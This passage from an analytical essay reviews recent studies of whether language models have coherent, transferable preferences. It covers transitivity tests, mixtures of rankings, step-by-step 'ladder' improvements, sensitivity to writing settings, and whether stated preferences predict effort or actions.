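Suppose a model's readiness to sacrifice a criminal swings widely from one answer to the next, while its views of an executive and a doctor hardly change. In Thurstone's formula, let the three have mean values of 2, 1 and 0, where a higher value means more likely to be sacrificed, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The choice probabilities are then

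$$P(\text{criminal over executive}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) \approx 0.63$$

$$P(\text{executive over doctor}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1.00$$

$$P(\text{criminal over doctor}) = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) \approx 0.75$$

Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be about 1.00, but it is 25 percentage points lower, even though all three figures come from one fixed set of mean values. Failing the test therefore rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every option. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own variance, so failing the test doesn't rule it out.

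A majority cycle would be stronger evidence, because Thurstone's formula can't produce one, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues show one such cycle: GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, fifty items make 19,600 groups of three, and Chawla and colleagues don't count how many contain a cycle, so this example can't show whether cycles are common or rare in the model's choices.

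### From failed transitivity to several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings. For each answer, it draws one ranking according to a set of weights, and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with an added chance of a coin toss. They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings. If the weights are $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, this is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\right)$$

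Two equally weighted rankings give 2, and a single ranking gives 1. Here are the results for the moral task, with the average shortfall in strong transitivity beyond what noise would produce:

| Model | Extra shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 |
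| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The two columns don't rise together, though we might expect them to if several rankings caused the failures of transitivity. GPT-OSS has the smallest shortfall and nearly four rankings. Gemma 4 fails the transitivity test, yet its fitted model has only one ranking. The same thing happened in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Something other than a change of ranking must cause the failures in those cases. One candidate is unequal variances. Another is that the language model compares each pair on whichever feature stands out, perhaps age for one pair and profession for the next.

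Some of the larger counts are also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.9 is almost at the limit of five, and the method recovered five rankings less reliably than one in simulations. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral task didn't converge properly.

The rankings are sometimes easy to interpret. Gemma 4's single ranking places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The human answers in the Moral Machine data split into three rankings. One, with a weight of 59%, resembles Gemma 4's, and another, with 26%, places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Those answers come from many people, so the split may reflect disagreement between people rather than individuals holding more than one ranking. Gemma 3's two rankings match neither pattern.

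The best evidence for several rankings comes from a prediction test. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted a single ranking and a mixture of rankings to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture did at least as well in most cases, with the largest gains for the moral task and the half-lives.

The gain on half-lives raises a difficulty, because an isotope's half-life isn't a matter of values. City populations also have right answers, yet four models needed more than two rankings to describe their guesses. DeepSeek-R1's main ranking put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two other rankings with a combined weight of 41% put it third. The paper describes such splits as "structured confusion" on factual questions and as value pluralism on moral ones. But the statistics look the same in both cases, and only the subject of the question differs. A model confused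 about whom to sacrifice would produce the same fit as one with several moral outlooks.

### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. For the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the closest mixture gives 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, missing each by about seven percentage points. The closest Bradley-Terry ranking gives roughly 0.76, 0.76 and 0.91, missing the last by 31 points. The mixture easily beats the single ranking by the standard Chawla and colleagues use but fails the one Wasson and colleagues use, and both results could be correct for the same model.

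Pooling answers across prompts can also affect the result. Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity within single prompts, but they fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. If a model followed one ranking under one wording and another under the next, the pooled answers would look like a mixture, even though the prompt determined which ranking it followed. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their own data, a mixture also fitted four of five models, so the two studies roughly agree on pooled data.

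The two studies also collected answers differently. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the first token. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, and some of their models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3, reason before they choose. A chain of reasoning that starts with the pedestrian's age may lead to a different choice from one that starts with the traffic signal. If so, each sample could follow its own ranking, and reading only the first token would miss this. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation makes choices more transitive.

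An earlier study from the same laboratory as Wasson and colleagues shows how much the method matters. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between simple gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They collected 20 answers per pair and calculated how much better the data supported each condition than no condition. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all in chat or instruct models. The mixture described the data best in most cases.

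The statistic favours mixtures when a model has no preferences, so this result does not necessarily contradict the low mixture rate on moral choices. Of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options, about 12% satisfy weak transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture condition. If a model makes every choice by coin toss, its observed majorities fit a ranking about 12% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance and so gives no evidence for weak transitivity. But its probabilities all lie near 0.5, well inside the mixture region, so the data support the mixture condition by a factor of almost 20. The base models' choices in the study consistently favoured the mixture, which could mean that the models drew on several rankings of the gambles or that they were guessing.

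Even when a mixture of rankings fits well, pairwise choices don't always determine which rankings are in it. An even split on every pair could come from equal use of xyz and zyx, of yxz and zxy, or of all six possible rankings. To distinguish these mixtures, researchers need to know which answers occur together. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at the models' written reasoning. If a model ranked everyone by vulnerability whenever its reasoning began with the duty to protect the weak, and by conduct whenever it began with the traffic law, that would be good evidence that the model has two rankings. If the stated reasons varied independently of the choices, the rankings would only be a convenient summary of the data.

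## Whether the preferences carry over to new cases, settings and conduct

Suppose someone gives each of 500 outcomes a different random number and always picks the outcome with the higher number. Their choices are complete and transitive, and a researcher who fits a ranking to enough of the pairs can predict the rest. But the researcher can't use the ranking to predict choices involving a 501st outcome, because the numbers don't depend on what the outcomes are.

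Nobody thinks GPT-4o's ranking is that arbitrary, but Mazeika and colleagues' test on held-out pairs couldn't have detected it if it were, because every outcome in those pairs already had a value from other pairs. Values should carry over to new cases. A model that gives weight to the dying mother's pain should give more weight to worse pain, and should still do so when the question comes up during another task. Its preferences should also show to some degree in its conduct. Three studies from June 2026 tested these kinds of transfer.

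### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list and varied one property of each across seven steps to form what they call a ladder. In one ladder, the fourth step is "A human is happy for ten minutes." On the lowest step the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest they feel happier than ever before. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, and human reviewers picked out 35 of the 146 ladders for revision. The researchers then kept the 100 ladders that passed three checks by GPT-5.5, one of which required it to put all seven steps in the intended order.

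When models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The harder test compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, such as saving an alligator from death. Each model answered 20 times per pair at temperature zero, ten times in each order. For one ladder and one alternative, this gives seven win rates, and a coherent model's win rate should never fall as the option improves:

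$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Each model produced 3,000 of these curves. On average across 16 configurations of ten models, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. GLM-4.5's curve for happiness against the alligator fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

If the win rate falls from above 50% to below it, the majority choices form a cycle. The model would choose the greatest happiness over a slightly lesser one, the lesser happiness over the alligator, and the alligator over the greatest happiness. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

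### How hard the strict test is to pass

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is less dramatic than it looks, because the first is a share of single answers and the second is the share of curves with no fall in any of their six steps. If each step had an independent 8.3% chance of being a fall, 59.5% of curves would pass.

An equally strict standard for the direct comparisons would require a model to get all 42 answers about a ladder right. Models did this for 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54%. Opus 4.6 without reasoning ordered 74% of ladders perfectly, and 76% of its curves never fell, so it did about equally well on both measures. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ordered 70% of ladders perfectly, but only 41% of its curves never fell, a gap that needs an explanation.

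Noise is one possible explanation for a fall in the curve. An indifferent model whose 20 answers at each step were independent coin tosses would produce a curve without a fall only about 0.2% of the time. The paper's example of a coherent curve has win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. Even a model with clear preferences, whose choice probabilities were exactly these, would produce a curve with a fall more than half the time if it gave 20 independent answers at each step.

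However, the answers weren't independent. At temperature zero, single-letter answers to the same prompt hardly vary, so a model that doesn't reason first has win rates of mostly 0%, 50% or 100%. An indifferent model that always answers "A" has a 50% win rate at every step, so its curve is flat and always passes. If small features of the wording decide each answer, with no lean towards either letter, an indifferent model passes about 3% of the time. A model with no preference can therefore get almost any strict score, depending on how it settles ties.

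Sampling noise is also a poor explanation for the cases where GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning, chose an option less often after it was improved. In most of these cases, the improvement must have switched the model's most likely answer from that option to the other in at least one order of presentation. But each improvement also changes the wording, and a slight effect of wording is enough to change the answer when the model's preference between the two options is weak. For models that reason first, some random variation remains even at temperature zero.

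Ajayi and colleagues define several checks that would help here but report no results from them. One simulates how often a curve would fall through sampling alone, and another counts the curves in which the favoured option changes more than once. They observe that win rates tend to be near 0 or 1 and interpret this as decisive commitment, but at temperature zero a slight leaning is enough to produce such rates.

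### What the trends show

Ajayi and colleagues also used measures that tolerate small dips. One statistical test looks for a rising trend across the seven steps, and it found a significant rise in 77.2% of curves. Another asks whether the steps help to predict choices that the researchers held out. For each ladder, they fitted

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c$$

where $P$ is the probability of choosing the ladder option, $t$ is the step from 1 to 7, and $\gamma_c$ allows some alternatives to be harder to beat than others. A positive $\beta$ means that better steps win more often.

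The researchers scored the predictions by pairing an answer in which the model chose the ladder option with one in which it didn't, and checking how often the formula gave the ladder option a higher probability in the first case. It did so 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step labels. The steps significantly improved prediction for 95.1% of ladder-model combinations.

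These results are evidence for transferable preferences, because the models responded to how intense a property was in sentences that Mazeika and colleagues never used. Values chosen at random would not produce this pattern. A defender of model values can explain the dips in the curves by saying that the models have a preference about which direction is better but apply it imprecisely when the alternatives are close.

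*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which used Mazeika's method on seven models, gives the defender more support. Its outcomes included saving different numbers of people of one religion or nationality, or animals of one species. The fitted values rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with a mean rank correlation of 0.9998. This is compatible with the ladder results because a fitted value combines many comparisons, so a fall against one alternative can be averaged out. Numbers are also easier to order than degrees of happiness, and Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that varied only in quantity.

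The strict score also rewards models for not responding to improvements in an outcome. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves that never fell (80.1%) but the lowest share that rose significantly (58.0%), and its average curve was nearly flat. Across the 16 configurations, the two shares have a correlation of about −0.54. A flat curve can be reasonable, because even the best version of an outcome may lose to a much more important alternative, but it doesn't show whether the model counts improvements in an option's favour.

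Opus also wrote the ladders, so it might have had an advantage with its own phrasing. No such advantage appeared in the direct comparisons, where several other models did as well or better. Its high score more likely comes from the flatness of its curves.

Incomparability could produce flat curves too. If ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life are incomparable, a little more happiness needn't change the choice, as in the small-improvement test. A model that always settles such cases the same way will have a flat curve, and one that picks arbitrarily will have an irregular one. Incomparability doesn't predict that an option will reliably beat the alligator and then reliably lose once it is improved. The strict score doesn't distinguish irregular falls from reliable ones. Paraphrasing each ladder several times would help to separate them, because only reliable falls should stay at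 the same step.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the falls in the curves can't be noise because they cluster by topic. When models answered without reasoning, about 40% of the curves for religion and personal freedom never fell, compared with 68% of those for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreement about religion and freedom in their training data. But noise would also affect topics unevenly, because it has the most effect where values are close. The topics also contain very few ladders: one for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

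### Reasoning, size and post-training

Six models answered the ladder questions both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rises significantly, no reasoning | Rises significantly, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
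| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning increased the share of curves that never fell in five of the six models, most of all in GPT-5.4 Nano. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models use evaluative knowledge they already have. But it also made significant rises less common in all six models, as the last two columns show, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves.

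With reasoning, the share of Nano's choices that the formula predicted correctly rose from 85.4% to 94.3%, while the share with shuffled steps rose only from 61.5% to 67.9%. Nano's choices became easier to predict from the quality of the options, so flattening probably isn't the whole explanation.

The GPT-5.4 family does not improve steadily with size. Mini did better than the full model, both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning did about as well as the full model with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model more coherent. They add that distillation makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

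Three models from one family are a small sample, and the strict score partly measures flatness. In direct comparisons between steps, however, larger models recognised improvements more reliably, as expected. Without reasoning, Nano chose the better step 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and the full model 99.0%. Ministral 3B, the smallest model whose size is in its name, chose it 90.8% of the time. The larger models' advantage didn't always show when they compared the improved option with something else.

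The base version of GLM-4.5 scored lowest, at 10.1%, while the post-trained version without reasoning scored 79.5%. Ajayi and colleagues say this offers "strong support" for the view that a base model is a superposition of many characters and that post-training selects from them.

The result may not support this view. If every character preferred a better step to a worse one, each character's win rate would rise or stay level as the option improved, and so would the average across characters. A base model that switched between coherent characters should therefore pass the test, apart from noise. This view can explain the falls only if the characters themselves are incoherent or the mixture of characters changes from one step to the next.

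How the researchers scored the base model may better explain the low figure. They calculated its answers from token probabilities, whereas the other models wrote a letter. If they kept those probabilities as decimals, a dip from 60.2% to 60.1% would be enough for a curve to fail. A win rate based on twenty written answers can change only in steps of five percentage points, so it usually wouldn't show a dip that small. The base model's curves rose significantly 87.4% of the time, more often than in any other configuration except Nemotron without reasoning. An appendix describes the base model's trend as going in the wrong direction, but the trend test counts only rises.

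Post-training may still make preferences more coherent. The formula was least accurate at predicting the base model's held-out choices (79.4%). A fair test would score the base and post-trained versions of several models the same way, from token probabilities.

### The same choice inside a different task

People rarely ask a model in isolation which state of the world it prefers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* placed such choices inside ordinary writing tasks. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A neutral version had no writing task. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering.

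In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which country has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. They tested whether a model's choices on each question differed between each pair of settings, and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was also 37%, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature. About 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect on which countries the model chose.

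Choices differed between settings in 40% of tests on the four subjective questions, but also in 31% of tests on the factual questions about life expectancy and democracy. Life expectancy in Peru doesn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a script, so on that question at least, the setting must have affected how the model recalled or weighed the facts. The same could happen with a moral choice while the model's values stayed fixed, which makes it harder to say what changed when the choices differ.

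The second experiment repeated Mazeika's procedure with 50 outcomes and fitted a separate set of values for each of five settings. The rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, and the average change between two settings was only 2.5 places out of 50. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, though each outcome had ten chances to do so because five settings form ten pairs.

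Small changes in rank can still alter a trade-off. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one fitted value by the other and compared this ratio across five settings. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest, while the ratios from two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The study fixed the value of "no change" at zero, so the ratios also become erratic for outcomes worth almost nothing.

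Some of the changes affect choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other settings.

The study describes Claude as the model most sensitive to setting and Llama 3.1 8B as the least. In the second experiment, 33% of Claude's rank changes were significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. Yet the average change was almost the same size, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Llama's answers were probably noisier, which makes a change of a given size harder to detect. Its smaller share of significant changes therefore doesn't mean that its preferences were more stable.

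Someone who thinks models have values could argue that a model may answer differently across settings while keeping the same values, as a speechwriter chooses different examples for a trade union and for employers without changing her own views. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Asking the model for its own view in each setting might help separate the two.

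This defence needs some way to identify the model's own view, and the neutral prompt isn't an obvious choice. Only the Reddit post differed more from the other settings, and the reasoning the neutral prompt produced resembled a formal essay. The defender could instead say that the model has a stable rule for adapting to its task. There is some evidence for this, since all five models ranked Global South countries higher in the video script and Global North countries higher in the neutral version. But even if the model had such a rule, a user couldn't infer from that which trade-off between lives and money it would make in an untested setting.

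Preferences can also change when the same task is posed as a different form of question. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make choices with no clear right answer, such as what to name a child. The way they asked for a preference affected which aspects of the options influenced the choice.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a reversal in four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A model advises a small business to call a sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job before one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the second lead. The expected values are $240 and $280, so either answer is defensible on its own, but the two are inconsistent unless the choice of whom to call first depends on considerations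 that don't affect the price.

### From stated preferences to effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The researchers first fitted rankings for seven models on four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. These rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. By Mazeika's standard, the models had highly coherent preferences.

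The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, the work would enter a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the outcomes, read each pair of texts in both orders and judged which was better written.

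| What the prompts compared | Share of wins for the first | Model–task combinations with a significant effect in the predicted direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make an effort or no instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect. But larger differences in fitted value didn't lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help. The prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't lead to better work than a prompt with no outcome. Models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

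When told to make an effort, the models wrote better, and the judges could tell. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models were already doing their best. The study concludes that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that an outcome motivates a model.

One reply is that post-training may teach models to work equally hard whoever benefits, as a good professional does. A translator who would rather save 1,000 people than one shouldn't produce a worse translation when only one life depends on it. But a translator who could do better, believed that 1,000 lives depended on the translation and cared about those people would surely try harder, so this reply doesn't explain why models do no better when more lives depend on their work.

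The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, and the experiment didn't measure whether they believed the offer. But they didn't ignore consequences altogether. When success would have funded something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from prompts that mentioned no outcome. The researchers chose harmful causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the low win rate may reflect a learned reluctance to assist with harm, which the fitted rankings didn't measure.

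A stronger defence is that preferences may guide what a model recommends without affecting how well it writes. Slama and colleagues, cited in the study, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A verdict on the dying mother is closer to advice than to effort in a writing competition. The competition results therefore count against the idea that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, but are weaker evidence on whether models have values that guide their judgments.

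### Ratings, choices and actions

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between models' preferences and less artificial behaviour. Using 5,144 situations from four collections, it compared how models rated responses to a situation, which response they chose when values conflicted, and what they wrote when given no options. Of the 17 model configurations with usable data, 10 kept the same relation between ratings and choices across all four collections. The pattern of values carried over best from ratings to choices and more weakly to free text.

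When the models later had to choose between their own earlier answer and prepared alternatives, all 17 preferred their own. The absence reading doesn't obviously predict this consistency. However, a model might favour its own style of writing, and the position of the options also influenced every configuration.

*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* built value rankings from chat questions in which a model could express either of two values. The rankings sometimes predicted how models answered new questions, but not consistently.

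Preferences inferred from a model's choices seem to describe its actions better than the preferences it states. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, estimated their preferences from those choices, and found that the estimates described the models' actions substantially better.

Games offer a harder test because a player's choices also depend on what they expect others to do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used three social dilemmas in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. In one, players draw on a shared resource. The researchers gave the models 24 different sets of priorities to follow and estimated how much weight each consideration had in their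 choices.

They allowed for several kinds of mistake. A player might plan only one move ahead, repeat its last action out of habit or occasionally choose at random. Without such allowances, a model that cared about the shared resource but planned badly would look selfish.

Abels and colleagues also estimated preferences from 15 standard tests in behavioural economics. These estimates didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. A model can therefore behave somewhat consistently across games without acting on the preferences it expresses in standard tests. Because the instructions supplied the priorities, the experiment can't show what an uninstructed model values.
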